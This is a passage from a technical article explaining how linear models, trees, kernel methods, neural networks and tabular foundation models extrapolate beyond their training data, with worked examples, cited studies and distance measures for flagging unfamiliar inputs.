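| 5 | 0.09 | 6.75 | 5.60 to 7.90 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 14.25 | 12.98 to 15.52 | 15 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 17.25 | 15.88 to 18.62 | 19.2 |
| 30 | 5.77 | 44.25 | 41.4 to 47.1 | 75 |
| 300 | 791 | 449.25 | 418 to 480 | 4,800 |

The interval contains the true output throughout the training range but no longer does just past x = 11. At x = 30 the prediction is 30.75 too low, more than ten times the interval's half-width.

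### What the interval leaves out

The derivation assumes that the true relation is a straight line. The interval therefore widens to allow for uncertainty about the line's slope and height, but not for the possibility that the relation is not a line.

The running example is an extreme case because its data have no noise. The value s = 0.488 comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a curve between 0 and 10, but the formula treats this misfit as random noise of about the same size everywhere. The true output exceeds the line by 0.05(x − 5)² − 0.5, which grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The half-width of the interval grows only roughly in proportion to that distance, so the curve eventually leaves the interval, however wide it starts.

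More data from the same range would make the interval at x = 30 more misleading. With a million inputs spread evenly between 0 and 10, the line's slope and height would be almost certain, and the interval would shrink to about 43.4 to 44.9. The fit would still look excellent, because R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for (0.991 with the eleven points), also describes only the training range.

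Penn State's notes restrict the formula to inputs within the range of the data and to linear relations with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, but software will apply it even when these conditions don't hold. This is the basis of King and Zeng's objection that a model's own variance formula cannot be used to test the model.

When the true relation is curved, the best line can change with the range of the inputs even though the relation stays the same, as Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. For the eleven inputs from 0 to 10, the best slope is 1.5. For the whole numbers from 0 to 30, it would be 2.5, and the line would predict 67.75 at x = 30.

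### Adding curvature

One remedy is to add x² as a second feature. The model is still linear in the statistical sense, because its prediction is a weighted sum of features. The same interval formula applies, with a longer expression for h. In the running example, the quadratic model's interval at x = 30 has zero width and contains only the true value, but only because the true relation is quadratic and the data have no noise.

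Suppose instead that each output had noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The noise would shift the prediction by a typical amount of √h, which depends only on the inputs and the form of the model.

| Form | Average error at x = 30 | Typical shift from noise at x = 12 | Typical shift from noise at x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.75 too low | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Quadratic | None | 1.5 | 21 |
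| Cubic | None | 3.2 | 194 |

The cubic can match the true curve by giving x³ a weight of zero, but it is useless at x = 30 because the data don't determine that weight precisely enough. Changing the weight by 0.01 and refitting the other weights moves the curve by at most 0.36 between x = 0 and x = 10, which would be hard to see in noisy data, but moves the prediction at x = 30 by about 152.

Even when the quadratic is the correct form, a line can predict more accurately if the data are noisy enough. With one unit of noise, the typical error at x = 30 is about 21 for the quadratic and about 31 for the line. With two units, the quadratic's error doubles to about 42, while the line's hardly changes. The line becomes more accurate once the noise exceeds about 1.5 units, although its interval is no more trustworthy than before.

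When data contain no noise, which is rare for measurements, a computer search can sometimes find the right form. *TabularMath* (2026) turned mathematics problems into programs that generate tables of inputs and exact answers. Symbolic regression, which searches over formulas, recovered every answer on 72 of the 100 tasks based on school-level problems, in a test where nearly all the answers lay beyond the training range.

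### Features that move together

With several features, an input can be far from the data even when each of its features has an ordinary value. The general formula for leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X is the table of training inputs with a column of ones for the constant, and x is the new input written the same way. Leverage is high when the new input lies far along a direction in which the training data barely vary.

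Suppose the analyst in the running example adds a second sensor, z, which reads 0.1 above x at the even values of x and 0.1 below it at the odd ones. The fitted model is 0.58x + 0.92z − 0.76. If the 0.1 differences had the opposite signs, it would have been 2.42x − 0.92z − 0.76. The data determine the sum of the two weights, 1.5, but barely constrain how it is divided between the sensors. When both sensors read 5, both models predict 6.74. When x reads 5 and z reads 7, the first predicts 8.6 and the second 4.9.

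Both readings are well within their past ranges, but the leverage at this input is about 36, six times the leverage at x = 30 in the one-sensor model. The half-width of the 95% interval is about 7, compared with 1.2 when both sensors read 5. The wide interval is a useful warning here because the problem is poorly determined weights, and the formula accounts for that kind of uncertainty.

### Shrinking the slopes

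Ridge regression is a common way to stabilise such weights. Instead of minimising the squared errors alone, the computer minimises

Σ (prediction for xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The analyst chooses λ, usually by cross-validation, and the penalty normally doesn't apply to the constant. With λ = 1 in the two-sensor example, the two versions of the data give predictions of 8.3 and 8.1 for the mismatched readings, instead of 8.6 and 4.9. The predictions are now close because the penalty makes the weights nearly equal. The sensors still never differ by more than 0.1 in the data, so the closeness isn't evidence that either prediction is right.

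With one feature, the ridge slope in the running example is 165 ÷ (110 + λ). For λ = 11 it is 1.36 instead of the unpenalised 1.5, and the effect of noise on the slope falls by 9%. The line still accounts for 98% of the variation in the training data, but its prediction at x = 30 drops from 44.25 to 40.8, farther from the true value of 75. As λ grows, the prediction at every x approaches 6.75, the average training output. Shrinkage helps when the unpenalised line would overshoot, but you can't tell from the training data alone whether it will.

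### How a classifier turns distance into certainty

Logistic regression is the standard linear model for classification. The weighted sum of features predicts the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of a class divided by the probability of the alternative. The model then converts the log-odds into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Suppose an engineer tests parts under loads from 0 to 10 and fits a model in which the log-odds of failure at load x are x − 5. The predicted probability of failure is 0.5 at x = 5 and 0.993 at x = 10. At x = 30 it is 1 to ten decimal places, or odds of 72 billion to one. These odds follow from the assumption that the log-odds keep rising in a straight line, and no realistic number of tests could support them directly.

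That assumption may be harmless for breaking loads, but it is badly wrong for a class with an upper limit. In the earlier "on target" example, only the training inputs 8, 9 and 10 were in the class. A logistic model fitted to the training data would give "on target" a higher probability at x = 30 than at x = 10, although the true output at x = 30 is far above the upper limit of 20.

Any cut between 7 and 8 separates the classes in those data perfectly, which causes a further problem. Ting (2025) explains in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* that the training error then keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights are best. Without a penalty on large weights, the fitting procedure keeps increasing the slope until it stops for some other reason, and the probabilities approach 0 and 1 even close to the cut.

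Averaging over the uncertainty in the weights reduces the overconfidence. Suppose the engineer knows that the log-odds are zero at x = 5 but is unsure of the slope, and gives the slope a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The average probability of failure is then about 95% at x = 10 and levels off at about 98% as x increases, which is the probability that the slope is positive. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a similar approach prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data in a common type of neural network. The engineer's 98% still assumes that the log-odds follow a straight line, so, like the prediction interval, it doesn't account for the chance that the straight line is wrong.

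### Why a superconductor search used a linear model

Despite these faults, a linear model has an advantage when the aim is to find something better than anything in the data, because it can predict values higher than any it was trained on. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a critical temperature, and physicists would like to find one that works at room temperature, around 295 K. *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (Lee, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues, 2024) used data in which the highest critical temperature was 250 K, for a material under high pressure. A model that only averages past outputs could not predict a higher one.

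They showed this with a toy problem in which the outputs followed y = 2x plus noise and the test inputs were larger than the training inputs. Ridge regression predicted outputs above the training maximum. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, fitted the training data better but never predicted above that maximum, and neither did a kernel method. On a second problem with a curved relation, ridge regression's predictions again exceeded the maximum but were poor.

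The final method combined nearest-neighbour and linear models. For each candidate material, it found the 10 most similar known superconductors, using 147 features calculated from chemical composition, and fitted a ridge regression to those 10 alone. When each known material was predicted from the others, the average error was about 5 K. One of these tests required real extrapolation, and the method accurately predicted the 250 K material from data that went no higher than 203 K.

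Lee and colleagues then applied a version trained only on normal-pressure data to about 153,000 materials. It predicted critical temperatures above 250 K for 64 of the materials that should be chemically stable, the highest being 316 K for LiCuF₄.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The highest critical temperature in the normal-pressure data was 135 K, so the top prediction is more than twice any temperature the model was fitted on. Ten examples can vary in at most nine directions, so in at least 138 of the 147 dimensions the ridge penalty, not the data, sets the slope to zero. The researchers also took the absolute value of each prediction to avoid negative temperatures, so a prediction of −300 K would be ranked as 300 K. Of the 64 candidates, 30 have a calculated band gap of at least 1 eV, which is typical of semiconductors and insulators, not metals.

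The researchers discarded predictions in which the contributions of individual features varied too widely. In the leave-one-out test, this filter removed about a third of the materials and cut the average error to about 3 K. They presented the candidates, including LiCuF₄, as targets for experiments, and knew of none that had been tested for superconductivity.

### Tests of linear extrapolation

Later work supports their worry about trees. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much energy it takes to remove an electron from a surface. Its average error was 0.12 eV for new materials in an ordinary test. When the researchers trained the model on values from 2 to 10 eV and tested it on values outside that range, the error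 rose to 1.87 eV.

But a linear model can still do badly. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) held out the 5% of materials with the highest values of a property and trained on the rest. Across 12 such tasks, ridge regression never had the lowest error. On one measure of stiffness, its average error was 151 GPa, compared with 46 GPa for their own method, which starts from a known material and predicts how its difference from the new one changes the property. In the two properties they plotted, the ridge predictions did not exceed the training range. A linear model can predict a record output only if the new input lies far enough in the direction of its weights, but a material with a record value may have ordinary features.

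Linear models have done better when researchers first found a suitable feature. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared straight lines in a single feature with random forests and neural networks on nine datasets, from melting points to fish weights. To build the feature, the researchers generated half a million random products of powers of the original features and kept the one that best matched separate validation examples. On random test cases, the lines had about twice the error of the complex models. When the researchers held out whole clusters of similar inputs, the lines' error was only 5% higher on average, and they beat the complex models on about 40% of the tasks. The complex models used default settings, so tuning them might have widened or narrowed the gap.

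Lin and colleagues offer one reason why a simpler model might predict better under new conditions. Suppose a flexible model learns the linear part of a relation plus some curvature, and in a new hospital or country the same curvature appears at only a fraction a of its old strength. The flexible model's error is then proportional to (1 − a)² and the linear model's to a², so the linear model is more accurate whenever a is below one half. Their proof assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both places, so it applies to a changed relation, not to extrapolation. It also guarantees nothing if the linear part changes.

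The most encouraging results come from Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*. They took features from neural networks already trained on a different chemical task and used them as inputs to a simple regression method. They trained this method on alloys in a 2018 database, with formation energies up to 1.575 eV per atom, and tested it on alloys added by 2021, with energies up to 4.416 eV per atom. For alloys with energies above the training range, the typical error was 0.88 eV per atom, compared with 2.78 for a neural network trained directly to predict formation energy. The main results used support vector regression, but ridge regression also extrapolated much better than the neural network.

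With hand-designed features instead of learned ones, the same simple method had an error of 2.26, so most of the improvement came from the features. In a separate test on layered compounds, the method predicted most unfamiliar host structures well but made larger errors on those based on graphite. Carbon was common in the training data, but graphite's electrons spread across whole sheets of atoms, and almost no other material in the data had this property.

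## What trees, kernel methods and neural networks do in the same place

Far from the training data, the predictions of most other common models level off like a nearest-neighbour model's, continue in a straight line like a linear model's, or return towards an average of the training outputs. An analyst can usually tell which from the model's formula, before fitting it. Neural networks need the most care, because a small change in design can completely change their predictions there.

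### Trees hold the value of the outermost leaf

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as whether a flat is larger than 80 square metres. Each route through the thresholds ends in a leaf, where the tree predicts the average output of the leaf's training examples or, in classification, the share of them in each class.

A tree's thresholds all lie between training inputs, so every input beyond the last threshold falls in the same leaf. In the running example, the standard fitting procedure with two levels of splits puts the last threshold at 8.5. The examples at 9 and 10 share the outermost leaf, and the tree predicts their average, 14.03, at x = 12, 30 and 300. If splitting continues until each leaf holds one example, the prediction above 9.5 is 15, the same as a nearest-neighbour model's with k = 1.

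With several features, trees have an advantage over nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour model matched the 5-year-old home of 4,000 square metres to an 80-year-old flat. A tree treats 4,000 square metres the same as any other area above its last floor-area threshold, so a split on age can still separate new homes from old ones.

Analysts rarely use a single tree. Random forests average trees fitted to random samples of the training data. Boosted models add up small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, as *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) explains of both methods. Every tree is constant beyond the last threshold, so the average and the sum are constant there too. With fully grown trees and the usual resampling, a forest predicts about 14.0 at x = 30, lower than the single tree's 15, because about 35% of the random samples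 leave out the example at x = 10.

*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outputs. Like a nearest-neighbour prediction, it therefore can't fall outside their range. This was a problem for the paper's corn yield forecasts, because the weather in some years was hotter and drier than anything in the training data. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) changed one input to a forest while holding the others fixed. The predicted radius of the planet TOI-163 b was the same for every stellar temperature below 4,500 K, including temperatures outside the training range.

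Trees can continue a trend if each leaf contains a straight line instead of a constant. If the outermost leaf contained a line through the examples at 9 and 10, the prediction at x = 30 would be 54. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) describes another method, where the trees set the parameters of a forecasting formula. The forecasts can go beyond the range of past data even though the parameters stay within their own past range.

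When they predict classes, trees have the same fault as the vote share. In the "on target" example, about 97% of the trees in a forest would put x = 30 in the target class.

### Local kernels fall back to a starting value

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian processes both predict with a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training example:

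prediction at x = m + Σ αᵢ × k(x, xᵢ)

The weights αᵢ come from fitting. The starting value m, called the prior mean in a Gaussian process, is often zero or the average training output. Many popular kernels are local, meaning that k shrinks to zero as the two inputs move apart. With these kernels, every term in the sum approaches zero far from the data, so the prediction approaches m.

The kernel k(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|/ℓ) is easy to check by hand. With noise-free data, a Gaussian process with this kernel depends only on the last training example once x is above 10:

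prediction at x = m + (15 − m) × e^(−(x − 10)/ℓ)

If m is the average training output, 6.75, and the length scale ℓ is 5, the prediction is 12.28 at x = 12 and 6.90 at x = 30, so it falls while the true output rises from 15 to 75. Smoother kernels can continue the trend for a short distance, but their predictions then approach m too.

The length scale ℓ determines what distance from the training data counts as far. With ℓ = 50, the prediction at x = 30 would still be 12.28. Analysts often choose ℓ automatically, by how well the model fits the training data, which carries the same risk as choosing k that way.

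The starting value doesn't have to be constant. If m is the fitted line, 1.5x − 0.75, the prediction at x = 30 is 44.26, almost the same as the line's 44.25. Some kernels are also not local. For example, k(x, x′) = x × x′ gives a linear model. So you can't work out a model's distant predictions just from knowing that it uses a kernel. A Gaussian process with a local kernel does at least give a wider interval as x moves away from the training data, up to a limit set by the analyst's assumptions.

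### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The ReLU activation returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output of a ReLU unit is therefore flat on one side of a threshold and linear on the other, so a network of these units is linear between thresholds.

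This network of ten units passes through all eleven points of the running example:

f(x) = 1.05 × max(0, x) + 0.1 × [max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) + ... + max(0, x − 9)]

The network's slope is 1.05 between 0 and 1 and rises by 0.1 at each whole number up to 9. It has no thresholds beyond 9, so the slope stays at 1.95. The network predicts 18.9 at x = 12, close to the true 19.2, but only 54 at x = 30.

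The network's design alone guarantees that its predictions eventually follow a straight line, but it doesn't determine which line or where it starts. Adding the unit 5 × max(0, x − 11) leaves the predictions at the training inputs unchanged but raises the prediction at x = 30 from 54 to 149. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the training error. It would not change this unit, because the unit doesn't affect that error.

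Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how quickly trained networks become linear. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which they call two-layer networks, trained on squared error. It also assumes that the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Pick any direction v from the origin, go out to the point x₀ = tv, and then take a further step of length h in the same direction. As t grows,

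f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β × h

where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. To bring the measured slope within ε of β, t has to be of the order of 1/ε, so going ten times as far out cuts the remaining error in the slope by about ten. An infinitely wide network has no last threshold, which is why its slope only approaches a limit.

Real networks seem to become linear even sooner. Xu and colleagues trained networks of various depths, widths and learning rates and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the linear result to deeper networks.

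### What a network would need to extrapolate correctly

A network that continues in a straight line outside its training data can keep predicting correctly there only if the true relation is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that this is enough if the training inputs also surround the origin, meaning that every direction from the origin passes through the region the data cover. Under the same assumptions as before, the network then approaches the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In theory, 2d well-chosen examples are enough for d features, with one on either side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes.

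An ordinary linear model needs less than this because it can only fit linear relations. A network can also fit curves, so it needs data on every side of the origin to show that the relation is linear in every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one feature constant in training or used only inputs from one side of the origin, the errors outside the data were much larger. The inputs in the running example range from 0 to 10, so they don't meet the condition. Subtracting their average before training, as analysts commonly do, would put the origin in the middle of the data.

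Fitting the training data isn't enough to make a model continue a curved relation correctly. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the relation. A two-layer network with squaring units continued a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer one didn't, because squaring repeatedly produces higher powers. Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their units and proved that these networks can follow a curve outside the training data.

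They also proved a condition for recovering a quadratic exactly, but it can't be sufficient as stated. It requires only examples along the axes, where the product of two different features is always zero, so those examples can't determine the weight on that product.

Another approach is to transform the features. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the sine curve from −π to π and tested it from π to 3π. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the true output, so always predicting zero would score 100%. The error was 156% with x as the input and 0.3% with sin x and cos x, although the network fitted the training data equally well both times. With sin x and cos x, the test inputs fall on the same circle as the training inputs, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

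The right features help only if the model can extrapolate from them. In a second test, Aguilar and colleagues used y = x², with training inputs from 1 to 2 and test inputs from 2 to 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns this relation into a straight line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, compared with 83% for a neural network given the same logarithms.

These results may be too pessimistic for some scientific problems. According to *Into the danger zone* (2026), a growing body of work in scientific computing finds that trained networks often generalise much further than the usual guarantees imply. The paper's own guarantees assume that the relation being learned belongs to a class of extremely smooth functions.

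### Networks that level off instead

Not every network continues in a line. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks on y = x² between −3 and 3, each with a different activation function. The ReLU network continued in a line. The sigmoid network levelled off in both directions, as the sigmoid function does, but it did so near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest output in the training data was 9. With sigmoid units, an analyst can predict that the output will level off but can't predict the value it will reach.

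GELU, an activation common in language models, is almost flat on one side and almost linear on the other. A GELU network's predictions still grew on both sides of the training data, because some of its units rose to the left and others to the right. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Predictions grew on both sides in 14 of the 15 GELU networks that Rocha and colleagues trained.

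Layer normalisation has a larger effect than the choice of activation. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying an input by 1,000 scales both the layer's values and their standard deviation by about 1,000, so the normalised values hardly change.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) turned this into a theorem in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Averaged over its random starting weights, an infinitely wide trained network makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For a plain ReLU network, that kernel grows with the size of the inputs, so the network doesn't fall back to a starting value, and for some training sets its predictions grow without limit. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the kernel is bounded, and so are the average predictions for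 any given training set.

Ziomek and colleagues also tried this on real data. They trained models to predict a measure of protein structure using proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation accounted for 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for a plain network and 27% for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. On proteins in the training range, all the models scored about 60%. The networks with layer normalisation did better on the larger proteins because they avoided extreme predictions. If the output had kept rising with size, predictions that levelled off could have been less accurate, and Ziomek and colleagues note that users sometimes want a linear trend to continue.

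### Unlimited scaling makes a ReLU classifier certain

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = e^(score of k) ÷ Σ e^(score of r), over all classes r

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%.

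Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered what happens when someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger number s. The thresholds of a ReLU network divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and the network is linear in each. Beyond some value of s, the point sx stays in one region for good. There the score of each class k is vₖ·(sx) + aₖ, so the gap between classes k and r is

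s × (vₖ − vᵣ)·x + (aₖ − aᵣ)

Unless (vₖ − vᵣ)·x is zero, the gap grows in proportion to s. One class's score eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin, so its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same weights v in any region, and it holds for almost every x. The result is the same as for logistic regression because a ReLU classifier is linear far enough out.

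Rescaling the scores after training can't fix this. If every score is divided by 10, for example, the probability still reaches the same value once s is about ten times as large. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, just as it didn't for the nearest-neighbour classifier at x = 30.

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial-basis networks, whose scores are sums of local kernels centred on the training inputs:

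score of class k = Σ αₖᵢ × e^(−γ|x − xᵢ|²)

Far from the data every term is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. The theorem also gives a sufficient distance. If r is the distance to the nearest training input, every probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A ÷ ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients α. For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 20, a distance of 2.63 is enough to bring both probabilities between 49% and 51%.

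The ReLU problem can appear even when only some of an input's features move away from the training data. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, showed this by extending the theorem to scaling only some of the features. Their model predicts the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. As the date moves later, the network's confidence still approaches 100%, even though the scan stays within its usual range. The proof treats the fixed features' contribution to the first layer as part of that layer's constants. This leaves an ordinary ReLU network of the moving features, to which the original theorem applies.

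Hoffmann and Klein report that near-certain predictions appear just a few years after a patient's last observation, in both simulated and real data. The evidence from real data is thin, because they trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and had only 103 observations from 2016 onwards to test on. Still, it suggests the problem can occur without extremely large inputs.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation prevents unlimited confidence by limiting the scores. The limit can still allow a probability of 99.9%. Batch normalisation, a similar step that rescales with constants taken from the training data, does not prevent unlimited confidence. Rashid and colleagues also show an example in which training on a set of unfamiliar inputs lowers confidence near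 the data, but confidence rises again farther out.

### Natural shifts can make networks less certain

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something that seems to contradict Hein and colleagues. As images and texts became less familiar, network predictions drifted towards a constant. The constant was usually close to the best answer a model could give without looking at the input at all:

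best constant answer = the value c that minimises (1/N) × Σ loss(c, yᵢ)

For squared error this is the average training output, which is 6.75 in the running example. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the proportion of each class in the training data.

The evidence covers eight datasets, including photographs with added noise, sketches of everyday objects and product reviews. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' predictions were to the best constant answer. The pattern held for three ways of measuring training error and for two main types of network. Some of the networks predicted a variance as well as a mean, and their variance increased as the test data became less familiar, so the pattern cannot be explained by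 all the outputs shrinking towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. Each layer of a trained network responds mainly to a few combinations of its inputs that were useful for the training data. Signals from rotated digits and noisy photographs matched these combinations less well, so they tended to weaken, most clearly in the later layers. The remaining signal came mainly from the constants built into the layers. When they calculated the output from those constants alone, it was close to the best constant answer.

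The best constant answer isn't always a cautious one. With ten equally common classes it gives each of them 10%. But if 98% of the patients in the training data were healthy, a classifier that falls back to it will call an unfamiliar patient healthy with 98% confidence. (Kang and colleagues also describe how to choose the training task so that the fallback is a refusal to answer.)

### Why both results hold

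Hein and colleagues' theorem is about scaling an input up without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues tested natural changes to data, which can't grow without limit. Suppose a two-class ReLU network with no bias terms gives a familiar photograph a gap of 5 between the two class scores, or 99.3% confidence. An unfamiliar photograph loses most of its signal passing through the layers and gets a gap of 0.1, or 52.5% confidence. Multiplying every pixel value by 100 also multiplies the gap by 100, so the unfamiliar photograph's gap would become 10 and its confidence 99.995%.

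A photograph can be brightened only so far, because pixel values have a maximum. For this reason, Hein and colleagues say their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. Ziomek and colleagues add that, with very many features, the kernel that describes a wide ReLU network is roughly constant for inputs of modest size. Most unfamiliar inputs may lie in that region, even if the network's outputs grow without limit farther out.

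Rocha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and also point to the normalisation layers in many modern networks. Another of their reasons, that probabilities can't grow without limit, is weaker because a probability can still approach 1, as Hein and colleagues proved.

For a ReLU network without layer normalisation, the kind of feature is therefore a reasonable guide to how the network will predict outside its training data. Dates, prices and doses can keep growing, so unlimited scaling is a realistic concern. For ordinary photographs and text, predictions are more likely to drift towards the best constant answer, although Kang and colleagues can't yet say exactly when this will happen. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network.

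### Pretrained models for tables

Since 2025, a new kind of neural network has overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026). The developer trains such a network once, on a huge number of other tables. An analyst then gives it a table of past examples and the new inputs, and it returns predictions without further fitting.

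For classification, TabPFN-3's last step is much like a nearest-neighbour vote. The class probabilities are a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on the examples that the network rates as most similar to the input. As in an ordinary vote, one class can therefore get nearly 100% even when the input is unlike any of the training data.

For numerical outputs, Aguilar and colleagues tested an earlier version of TabPFN on the same two curves. On the sine curve, its error was 226% with x as the input and 0.1% with sin x and cos x. On y = x², its error was 85% even with the logarithms, and they report that its predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs.

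The 226% error on the sine curve is too high for the model to have simply flattened out like a tree. If the test inputs were evenly spread, a constant prediction between −1 and 1 could not have an error above 157%.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine pretrained models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three real datasets. The first task was to predict whether Americans vote, with training data from outside the South and test data from the South. The second was to predict high lead levels in children's blood, with the data split by household poverty. The third was to predict whether home-equity loans would be repaid, with different proportions of good and bad outcomes in the training and test data.

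They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They report that all nine models lost accuracy under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060. The losses were largest for the lead data and smallest for the voting data, where two of the models needed too much computation to run. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because its breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few cases where models did slightly better on the shifted data. It also lists TabPFN-3 among models pretrained on real data, but Prior Labs says it used only synthetic data, so the comparison between types of pretraining is doubtful.

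The small gaps don't show that these models extrapolate well, because the tests involve different populations and different proportions of outcomes, not inputs outside the training range. A Southern voter, for example, can have the same age, income and education as a voter elsewhere. ROC-AUC also depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are overconfident.

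### The models side by side

The numbers below are for the running example, where the true output at x = 30 is 75.

| Model | Behaviour far from the data | Prediction at x = 30 | Stated confidence far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | Constant | 13.08 | Constant, often 100% for one class |
| Linear or logistic regression | Straight line | 44.25 | Interval widens, but one class probability approaches 1 |
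| Fully grown tree | Constant | 15 | Constant, 100% for one class |
| Random forest of such trees | Constant | About 14.0 | Constant, often near 100% for one class |
| Tree with a line in each leaf | Straight line | 54 | Depends on the method |
| Gaussian process, local kernel with ℓ = 5 | Returns to its starting value | 6.90 | Interval widens up to a limit |
| Radial-basis classifier | Scores return to zero | Not applicable | Equal probability for every class |
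| ReLU network, no layer normalisation | Straight line | 54 for the ten-unit example | One class probability approaches 1 |
| Sigmoid network, or ReLU network with layer normalisation | Levels off | Depends on the fitted weights | Levels off, possibly at a high value |
| Deep network on naturally shifted images or text | Drifts towards the best constant answer | Not applicable | Drifts towards the training proportions of the classes |
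| TabPFN | No simple rule known | Not tested | Weighted share of training labels in TabPFN-3, can be near 100% |

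## Measuring how far a new input lies from the training data

Several of the models in that table stay as confident, or become more so, as an input moves away from the training data. For a dependable warning, an analyst therefore has to compare the new input with the training inputs separately. This comparison doesn't require outputs, so the analyst can make it before acting on a prediction, but it can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

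The measures below are ordered roughly from least to most computation. Nearly all of them flag x = 30 in the running example. They differ more on less obvious cases, such as unusual combinations of ordinary values and gaps in the middle of the data.

### The range of each feature

For a range check, the computer stores the smallest and largest training value of every feature. It flags a new input x unless

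smallest training value of feature j ≤ xⱼ ≤ largest training value of feature j, for every j

In the running example, this check flags anything below 0 or above 10, and in the house-price example it flags the home of 4,000 square metres. The analyst can also see immediately which feature is responsible. The check catches many data errors too, such as an age of 999 entered to mean "unknown".

A range check misses unusual combinations of values. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient passes the range check, although the training data includes no Hispanic patients over 40.

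With many features, the check also gives false alarms. Suppose a new input comes from the same source as 1,000 training inputs. For any one continuous feature, the new value falls outside the training range if it is the smallest or largest of all 1,001 values, which has a chance of 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. With 100 independent features, the chance that at least one value falls outside its range is about 18%.

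### Distance from the centre

The Mahalanobis distance D allows for correlation between features:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average training input and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between x and the average. With two standardised features (average 0, standard deviation 1) whose correlation is r, an input (a, b) has

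D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

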